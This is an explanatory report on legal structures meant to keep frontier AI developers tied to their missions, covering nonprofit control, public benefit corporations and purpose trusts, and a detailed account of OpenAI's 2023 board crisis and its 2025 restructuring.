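# Independent boards and benefit trusts as safeguards at frontier AI developers

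## How companies are controlled, and the legal forms meant to protect a mission

Frontier AI developers build AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both depend on very large sums from investors, and leaders of both have warned that the technology could do grave harm. Each has a second body above its management, a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Both arrangements are based on much the same idea, that some decisions, such as whether to release a model that may be dangerous, should not rest only with people who make money from releasing it.

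Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, looked for firms in which self-appointed people can override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit. They found three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They call such people "guardians" and describe them as agents without principals, because they act on behalf of society but answer only to themselves. A company without guardians is a useful starting point for seeing what guardians can and cannot do.

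### Who decides in an ordinary company

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both fall under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section makes the board responsible for managing the business or directing those who manage it. Shareholders cannot order the company to release a model or hold one back, but they can replace the directors, so control of a company depends largely on who chooses its board. An independent director is a board member who neither manages the company nor depends on it financially.

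Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the people or purposes they serve. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes a duty of loyalty, which forbids directors to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer to the business decisions of directors who have met both duties. In a conventional company, directors must serve shareholders' returns. They may look after employees, customers or the public only insofar as this also benefits shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. When control of the company is up for sale, a stricter standard named after the *Revlon* case requires directors to follow a process reasonably designed to get the best price.

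A company can issue several classes of shares with different voting and economic rights, so that founders keep most of the votes after selling most of the value. At Anthropic, a single share held for the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When one holder can elect most of a listed company's directors, stock exchanges treat the company as controlled and exempt it from some of their governance rules. One of these is the rule that independent directors must run the committee that nominates new directors, according to the Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* The exemption is available whether the holder is a founder or a trust that exists to protect a mission.

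### Two dangers and one proposed safeguard

Commercial pressure pushes a company to build or release faster than is safe, even if no one wishes for harm. It comes from investors, customers, rivals and employees' shareholdings. Fried and Reiter list the channels through which, on the usual account, it reaches guardians: the company needs its next round of funding, its strategic partners have their own aims, its founders need placating, and employees who hold shares care about the price. The sums at frontier developers make this pressure strong. When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, it had nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and Google was both a supplier of that computing and a buyer of the shares. Six months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported annualized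 revenue of $47 billion. Revenue on that scale, and the growth needed to pay for the computing, comes from releasing models to customers. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is most reliable if someone other than Amodei can hold the company to it.

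An executive power grab is a company leader's use of the firm, or of its AI systems, to escape control by anyone else. It can happen through lawful, undramatic steps. A chief executive influences the choice of directors, decides what they hear, and becomes too valuable to staff and investors for the board to risk a dismissal. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, selected the board that now supervises him. If so, the first of those steps can happen without a conspiracy. AI may add a new route. An executive who wants to do something improper normally needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or report it. AI systems that do more of the company's work could reduce that dependence, though this is a conjecture about future systems, and no court or regulator has had to deal with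 a case.

There is a fair argument that one independent body can guard against both dangers. If that body appoints and removes the directors, the board doesn't depend on the chief executive or the investors for its seats and can refuse either of them. A veto over a model's release also works the same way no matter who wants the release.

The argument against independent guardians starts with a conflict between the usual defences. Founders who want to protect a company from impatient investors concentrate votes among a few trusted people, but this removes the outsiders best placed to dismiss a founder. Investors who want to restrain a chief executive gather votes themselves, which increases the commercial pressure. An independent body may need the investors' support to confront the chief executive, and the chief executive's support to confront the investors. If the investors and the chief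 executive agree with each other, it has the support of neither. Critics usually say that guardians will do too little because they give in to money. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and setting back their own mission. On either view, the legal form matters because it determines how secure the guardians' positions are and who can hold them to account. American companies have used three forms.

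### Control by a nonprofit

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not distribute its profits to the people who run it. But it can own or control a company that does have shareholders, usually through the right to appoint that company's directors. OpenAI is structured this way. A nonprofit's directors often choose their own successors, so no outside group can vote them out.

A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf and can investigate a charity, sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, and challenge a transfer of its assets. Members of the public generally cannot bring such cases themselves. Because the attorney general's power lies outside the company, investors and managers cannot vote it away. Fried and Reiter observe that OpenAI found it difficult to curb the power of its guardians in 2025 because it had begun as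 a nonprofit supervised by Delaware and California, whose attorneys general agreed to the new structure only on conditions.

The form depends on the judgement of a public official with many other duties. An attorney general decides whether to act, generally learns of trouble after it has begun, and can agree to changes as well as refuse them. Jesse Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI, facing a poor reception from stock market investors, asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. This kind of supervision is strong against outright diversion of charitable assets but much weaker on questions such as whether a model needed another month of testing.

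### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. Delaware created the form in 2013, and its rules are in sections 361 to 368 of title 8 of the state's code. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or soon will be.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the board's central duty, which is to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter, for example, commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The statute assigns no weights to the three interests and sets no minimum for any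 of them.

The test for meeting the duty is lenient. A director satisfies it with a decision that is informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a board had to choose between releasing a model now and spending three more months on safety tests at a cost of $2 billion in sales, directors who had studied the question and had no personal conflict could choose either. The legal form therefore allows a board to put safety first but puts little pressure on it to do so.

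In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, first applied this test to a change of control. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education, was running out of cash. Two lenders that held about a quarter of its common stock offered a rescue that let them raise their stake to about 85% by converting debt into shares. They would get the shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal. The judge dismissed the suit in *Drakes Landing*, holding, according to Cooley, that the best-price standard cannot govern directors who must weigh three interests. The plaintiffs had challenged only the search for better financing, and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or about other people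 affected.

Under this ruling, an AI developer's board may turn down the highest bidder on safety grounds without breaching its duty to shareholders. But the court's deference to boards, which protects such a refusal, also protected a deal that could give lenders most of a mission-led company. The judge left open whether stricter review might apply when a public benefit corporation is sold.

Directors who get the balance wrong risk little personally. Two other sections of the code allow a company to cover its directors' legal costs and free them from paying damages. For the purposes of those sections, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director with a large holding of company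 stock can therefore vote on how much profit to give up for safety and still count as disinterested.

At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on the public benefit. It must cover the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress, factual information on the results, and an assessment of success. The board therefore judges its own performance against standards it chose. A charter can require publication, more frequent statements or certification by an outside body, but the statute requires none of these.

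A company used to need a supermajority vote of its shareholders to give up PBC status. In 2020, Delaware removed that requirement from Section 363 and ended the right of shareholders who opposed the change to have a court value their shares. The ordinary rules for amending a charter now apply, so the board proposes the change and a majority of the outstanding votes approves it, unless the charter sets a higher bar. Whoever holds those votes can end the mission's legal protection. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already dropped PBC status.

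### Who may sue a public benefit corporation

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and under section 367 the plaintiffs must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% of outstanding shares or shares worth $2 million. An earlier version of the section, which Justia's *Derivative suits* (2019) preserves, covered only derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The current version covers every type of action, so a small shareholder cannot avoid the threshold by suing in his or her own name.

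Anthropic's recent history shows how much it matters whether a company is private or listed. In May 2026, while it was still private, investors valued it at $965 billion, so a 2% stake was worth $19.3 billion. The large cloud computing companies together invested $15 billion in that funding round, about 1.6% of the company's value, so that investment alone would not have allowed even them to bring a case.

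In November the shares began trading. Hindustan Times reports that the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, of which 2% would be $30 billion. The lower threshold of $2 million now applies, which is roughly 24,100 shares at that price. A small fund, a campaigning foundation or a wealthy individual could afford that. The value of the stake needed to sue had fallen by a factor of nearly 10,000 since May.

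A shareholder who is allowed to sue can still lose. Courts apply the same test, which is lenient toward directors, whether the shareholder claims that the company neglects safety or that it neglects profit, and there is more money behind claims about profit.

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, even if the charter defines that benefit as the good of humanity. People injured by a product keep their ordinary legal claims, and OpenAI faces several wrongful-death suits of that kind. But those suits concern particular injuries and cannot oblige a board to honour its mission.

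### The purpose trust

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for someone else, the beneficiary, who can go to court if the trustee is careless or dishonest. A purpose trust pursues an aim rather than benefiting named people, so nobody has an obvious right to take the trustee to court. The attorney general can do so for charitable trusts, and Delaware relies on an "enforcer" for trusts with other purposes.

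Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, sets out who can enforce such a trust. The document that creates the trust can name an enforcer. If it names nobody, or if the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery appoints one. Someone with an interest in the trust's purpose, beyond a general public interest, may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the trust's terms prevent it. The terms can also give one person the exclusive right to go to court. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, added that last option and applies to trusts whenever they were created.

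The aim of a purpose trust is harder to change than its trustees. Section 3541, in Counsel Stack's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026), permits a change of purpose only through a court or by a formal agreement among the people concerned. Since the 2025 act, every serving enforcer must consent to such an agreement in writing, or at least state in writing that they do not object. The law firm Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) presents this as a way to settle matters without the time and expense of a court case. By choosing the enforcer, a trust's founders also choose who can block or allow a later change of aim.

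Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an example of that choice. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the original terms, which they helped to draft as the company's outside lawyers. The trustees were there to watch over the company, but the only parties who could take them to court to enforce the trust were the company itself and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. This is a sensible protection against trustees who abuse their position, but it does little about trustees who give way too easily, because a company that has got what it wanted has no reason to sue.

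A trust controls a company only through the property it holds, so its power depends more on the trustees' shares, and the votes attached to them, than on the label "trust".

### Six questions for each case

The legal forms leave most of the important details to charters, trust agreements and private contracts, so companies with the same form can differ widely and companies with different forms can be much alike. These six questions bring out the differences.

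1. Who appoints the body? Members who owe their seats to the chief executive start at a disadvantage in restraining one. Members who choose their own successors avoid this, but may drift away from the purpose with nobody to correct them.

2. Who can remove it? Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off from a plan that investors really dislike if investors have the power to throw them out. He regards this as a merit of Anthropic's design. Someone who fears commercial pressure more than reckless guardians would call it the main defect.

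3. What can it stop? The power to elect directors is broad but slow, and its effect depends on what the directors then do. A veto over a model release is narrow and works at once.

4. What is it told? Nobody can halt a release that they learn of afterwards. Anthropic's trustees, under the 2023 terms, could request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, and the company could withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

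5. Who can override it? An override is a rule by which others can outvote, amend or dissolve the independent body. Some overrides appear in no document: staff who threaten to resign together, or a partner who supplies the computing, may be able to undo a decision that was legally sound.

6. What do its members stand to gain? Shares in the company are the plainest case, but salaries, future jobs and friendships count too. A member with no stake at all has a different weakness, which Fried and Reiter stress: nothing rewards that person for pursuing the mission well, and the cost of a mistake falls on others.

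## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and loses, November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board did well on most of these questions in 2023. It chose its own members, investors had no vote over it, its independent directors held no shares in the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive whenever it lost confidence in him. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

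### A nonprofit board over a capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. To help raise it, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and offer employees something close to startup shares while the nonprofit stayed in control.

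OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment. A $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, so if the stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower multiples in later rounds.

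The cap determined who would get the money if AGI turned out to be extraordinarily profitable. It did much less to reduce the pressure to release products quickly, because investors still wanted the returns below the cap. The Fletcher School describes Microsoft's share of future profits as capped at 100 times its first investment of $1 billion, so Microsoft could have earned up to $100 billion before reaching the limit.

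OpenAI relied on rules about control to restrain that pressure. The nonprofit ran the partnership as its general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners, who share the profits without managing the business. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. A later operating agreement, which the campaign Not For Private Gain quotes, also ranks the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". Unlike the directors of a public benefit corporation, OpenAI's directors had no duty to weigh investors' returns.

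Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the nonprofit's board. It invested another $10 billion in 2023, and much of its contribution was the computing power OpenAI used to train and run its models.

The board had eight members in March 2019 and six by November 2023. Three of the six worked for the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four votes made a majority, so the independent directors could dismiss Altman only if Brockman or Sutskever joined them.

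Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. In the testimony, which the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That became possible when several directors left in quick succession, for reasons he could not recall. The board had held the formal power to dismiss the chief executive since 2019, but it could use that power only because some seats happened to be empty.

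### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever asked Altman to join a video meeting at noon, where the directors told him they were dismissing him. This is Brockman's account, which Fortune (2023) reported the next day. Brockman was not at the meeting, and the other directors removed him as chairman.

The directors announced the decision the same day in a statement (OpenAI, 2023). They said they had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered them in doing their job, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said that Brockman would stay on and report to her, but he resigned within hours. That evening, SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report from The Information that three others had also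 left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

Sutskever remembers a call that weekend on which Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. A second call included Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever opposed the merger, and he recalls the other directors being much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

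Murati was pressing for Altman and Brockman to return. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department.

In a letter to the board published on Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They threatened to move to the new Microsoft unit and wrote that Microsoft had assured them the unit had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati. Sutskever also signed, three days after he had helped to dismiss Altman.

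Many signatories also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a sale in which investors led by Thrive Capital would buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, according to press reports at the time. The sale would have let some staff cash in their shares for the first time. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and a mass departure would have ended it.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman rejoined the company, but neither regained his board seat at that point. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to keep his seat. Toner and McCauley resigned. At the end of the month, OpenAI announced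 that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. The new directors promised an independent review of what had happened.

### What the directors had against Altman

The reasons for the dismissal emerged gradually over nearly three years. Most came from people who took part in it, several of whom testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, brought against the company and Altman.

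Toner spoke first, telling the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the board had fired Altman to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission, as Fortune (2023) reported. In the same interview she said the dispute was about trust, not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*.

*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports examples that Toner gave in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while he presented himself as a director without a financial interest. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and, after she published a paper that compared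 OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, had misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

These examples are not equally serious. ChatGPT was a new interface on a kind of model that OpenAI already sold to developers, and management may not have expected it to matter much. OpenAI has said that Altman held the fund only temporarily and had no financial interest in it. Misinforming a board about safety processes is much more serious, but Toner did not publish the documents that would let an outsider check the claim.

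The trial in May 2026 added sworn testimony. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She had joined the board in 2018 cautiously optimistic about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors, but she said it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. Murati's main concern was that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. She also said that he had at times deceived her.

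The most detailed document is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote in 2023 at the request of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo. On its first page he accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, in a self-deleting email, because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He told the court in 2026 that he had spent a year gathering such evidence and had discussed Altman's removal with Murati for a long time, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

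In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer showed that much of the memo relied on Murati. Most or all of the screenshots came from her, as did the claim that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked him about it. Sutskever also did not speak to several people whose experiences he described. When the lawyer asked why, he said that it had not occurred to him.

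One passage of the memo concerned safety directly. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He testified that he thought he knew at the time, but realised in hindsight that his knowledge was second-hand. He also said that he had learned nothing since that changed his view.

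Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person", that there had been misunderstandings, and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also criticised how the directors handled his removal.

None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own contested decision to dismiss Altman. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. Sutskever also still held an OpenAI stake that he valued in court at about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But the witnesses' interests did not all favor criticizing Altman. Sutskever stood to lose a great deal of money by damaging OpenAI and still repeated the substance of his charge. Murati, who campaigned for Altman's return in 2023, described his conduct in much the same terms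 as the directors who had opposed his return.

### The law firm's review

The new board appointed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. They finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report.

In that summary, OpenAI attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of the relationship between Altman and the earlier board. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but hastily, without notifying the people most affected, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed. He added that its concerns had not been about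 product safety or security, the company's finances, or its statements to customers and business partners. On the day it published the summary, OpenAI also announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

The lawyers' best-known conclusion is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal was not warranted, which is a different claim. Conduct that mandates removal leaves a board no choice, but boards often dismiss chief executives for less. The published summary contains no finding that this board was wrong to dismiss Altman.

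The summary also leaves open whether safety was involved. No published evidence suggests that the directors wanted to stop a particular model or slow OpenAI's research, and Toner ruled out a safety dispute. But two of the complaints, Toner's about safety processes and Sutskever's about GPT-4 Turbo, concerned what Altman told colleagues about safety checks. A board that cannot rely on such statements cannot judge whether a release is safe. McCauley made this connection when she testified that the directors doubted their own oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The review's distinction between trust and safety describes the quarrel accurately enough, but it matters less for oversight because the board's knowledge of safety depended on trust.

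A committee of the board that took over after Altman's return commissioned the review, and outsiders cannot compare the summary with the report. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who led the committee, but he had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge it.

### How a lawful dismissal came undone

The board's legal power worked as OpenAI had designed it. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, and he lost his position at once. WilmerHale later confirmed that they had the authority to do so. No court reversed the decision, and no investor had a contractual right to. OpenAI's governing documents did not require the directors to resign on 21 November. They still had legal control of the company, but they gave way because they could no longer run it.

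The staff were the first to desert the board. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, and this was probably the board's worst mistake. The share sale gave employees a direct financial reason to want Altman back. Many also admired him, many disliked an unexplained upheaval, and some presumably signed the letter because everyone around them was signing. The letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered. Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about his own shares when he changed sides and that he wanted to save the company from destruction. The letter does show that the agreements in which employees had accepted the mission's priority over their own stakes had little force once both were in danger, since such agreements can stop an employee from suing over lost money but not from leaving.

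Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Without it, employees who resigned would have lost their pay and shares, and some would surely have hesitated. Microsoft said it would match their compensation, and it had the computing power they needed to continue the same work under the same leaders. Gerut (2024) notes in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Altman throughout. OpenAI had kept Microsoft off the board to protect the mission, but Microsoft was still just as important to the company and did not need a vote to influence the crisis.

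The board also did little to explain its reasons publicly. Keeping its plans secret before the vote made sense, because Altman might have thwarted them, but secrecy afterwards only hurt the board. By McCauley's account, directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing "an evil coup", while the board had published a single sentence about candour. Publishing the memo's screenshots might have helped, but it would have exposed Murati as the source while she was running the company. By the time she lost that post, she was on Altman's side. Murati, the board's best witness, testified publicly two and a half years later, too late to affect the outcome.

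An exchange about the mission shows how isolated the directors had become. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. Toner has said that she was responding to a company lawyer who claimed that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, which she called an intimidation tactic. She had a good legal case, because the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission, not to the survival of a subsidiary. But the argument gave employees, whose cooperation the board needed, no reason to support it, and Sutskever, who had voted with her, thought she was wrong in these circumstances.

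By Monday the directors could either hold on and govern a company with hardly any staff, or negotiate. The merger with Anthropic might have supplied new leaders and researchers, but it had already failed.

### Three readings of the reversal

One reading is that the board was right but overpowered. Four people who had worked closely with Altman have described the same kind of dishonesty under oath, and one of them had fought for his return. Even with more careful planning by the board, Microsoft could still have hired the whole staff, and the staff would still have been about to sell their shares. On this view, OpenAI made the decisive mistake in 2019, when it gave its employees equity and began to depend on investors for computing. Within weeks of the crisis, Chowdhury argued more broadly in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that companies cannot police themselves and that governments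 and nonprofits need help policing them.

A second reading is that the directors were right about Altman but unprepared for what would follow. Sutskever now calls the process rushed and blames the directors' inexperience "in board matters". His memo suggested people the directors might talk to, and he knew of no effort to do so. The directors chose an interim chief executive without making sure she would support them. They did not prepare Microsoft or have a fuller explanation ready for the staff. But preparing would have required telling more people, and every additional interview would have raised the chance that Altman, who had allies on the board, found out. A review by outside lawyers before the vote might have reduced that risk, and would have given the directors findings they could publish without naming their sources.

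The dismissal may also have been unjustified and its reversal healthy. The directors never let Altman answer the accusations. Much of the written case against him was secondhand information from one colleague, and its author later stressed "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Within a day or two of dismissing him, the directors discussed giving the company to a rival. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director, is married to Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's lawyer drew attention to these links. They are not evidence of an improper motive, but they show that a director without shares may still have ties worth asking about. On this reading, Fried and Reiter's worry about overactive guardians applies, because four directors nearly destroyed the company they had been appointed to look after, and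 the employees prevented it.

The staff letter supports this last reading less than it appears to. It shows what more than 700 employees wanted, but most of them did not know the grounds for the dismissal, because the board had not told them. The review also did not conclude that the decision was wrong. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission and should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. His opinion about OpenAI assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events, but these general principles are ordinary governance.

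The second reading best fits the evidence now public. The directors had real grounds for distrust, but they acted on them before testing the evidence or preparing for the reaction. It is harder to say whether a well-prepared board would have won. Such a board would have kept more staff and faced less public hostility, but it would still have had to persuade employees to put a large payout at risk, with Microsoft ready to hire them if they refused.

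### An ambitious executive, backed by the market

In November 2023 the board was trying to restrain a chief executive who, if its members were right, controlled what the directors knew and tried to influence who they were. This is why the attempt to remove Toner matters. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who argued during the crisis that her departure would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint sympathetic directors and keep control indefinitely.

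Removing Toner would have left five directors, three of them executives, so the arithmetic is plausible. Sutskever has admitted that he supported her removal at one point, and he found it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. But the plan would also have needed his vote for the new appointments, and he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. Gwern inferred Altman's intention from the number of seats, and nobody has produced direct evidence of it.

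The failed dismissal strengthened Altman, whatever he intended, because every later director would know that the last board to remove him had lost most of its members within a week. He did accept some limits, spending almost four months without a board seat and agreeing to the review. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified in 2026 that she had worried at the time that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The company dissolved her team at the end of 2024, and she left.

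Commercial interests decided the outcome, because the share sale and Microsoft's money and computing power strengthened Altman's position. The independent directors had no financial stake, which protected their judgement but left them nothing to bargain with. The crisis did not test whether directors without shares would refuse a dangerous release, because nobody asked the board to approve one.

The release of ChatGPT a year earlier would have been a better test of that kind. Toner later said in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, that the release showed how quickly such companies make decisions under competitive pressure, and that rivals then skipped internal safety procedures to catch up. The board had the authority to ask for a delay or more testing, but it did neither because nobody had told its members that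 a release was planned.

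## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the conditions set by two attorneys general

The directors who took over after the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 gained full legal control of a company whose investors had no vote. In December 2024, they proposed giving up that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed them to reconsider. Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit chooses the company's directors and can stop the release of a model, but it has much less control over the rest of the business.

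### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares

In a post on 27 December 2024, OpenAI said that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, while large companies were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI (OpenAI, 2024). Its directors explained that investors wanted to back OpenAI but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

The profit cap was the plainest difference from conventional equity. Another was that investors would gain nothing financially if OpenAI achieved AGI, because of the way the company would license such tools (Fortune, 2024). An investor who believed OpenAI's forecasts was therefore buying a stake that would stop paying if the company succeeded. OpenAI also complained that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a feature it had presented as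 a protection in 2019.

In a May 2025 letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman also argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He has a point, since a cap takes effect only at enormous profits, which a company with strong rivals may never earn. But a cap that was unlikely to take effect would also have cost investors little. Some investors may have just disliked its complexity, though others presumably wanted it gone because they thought such profits were possible.

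Ordinary shares also make it much easier to list a company on a stock exchange, because buyers there expect the same kind of stock that other listed companies offer. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

### The plan of December 2024 and its reversal

Under the December plan, OpenAI's for-profit arm would have become a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have received shares at a value set by independent financial advisers and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Its only power over the company would have been a minority shareholder's votes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) puts the stake then under discussion at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but only 9% at the $340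 billion valuation it was reportedly seeking from new investors.

The plan would also have removed most public oversight, because the attorneys general could supervise OpenAI's business only through the charity that ran it. With the nonprofit reduced to a shareholder, only shareholders could have complained that the company was neglecting its mission.

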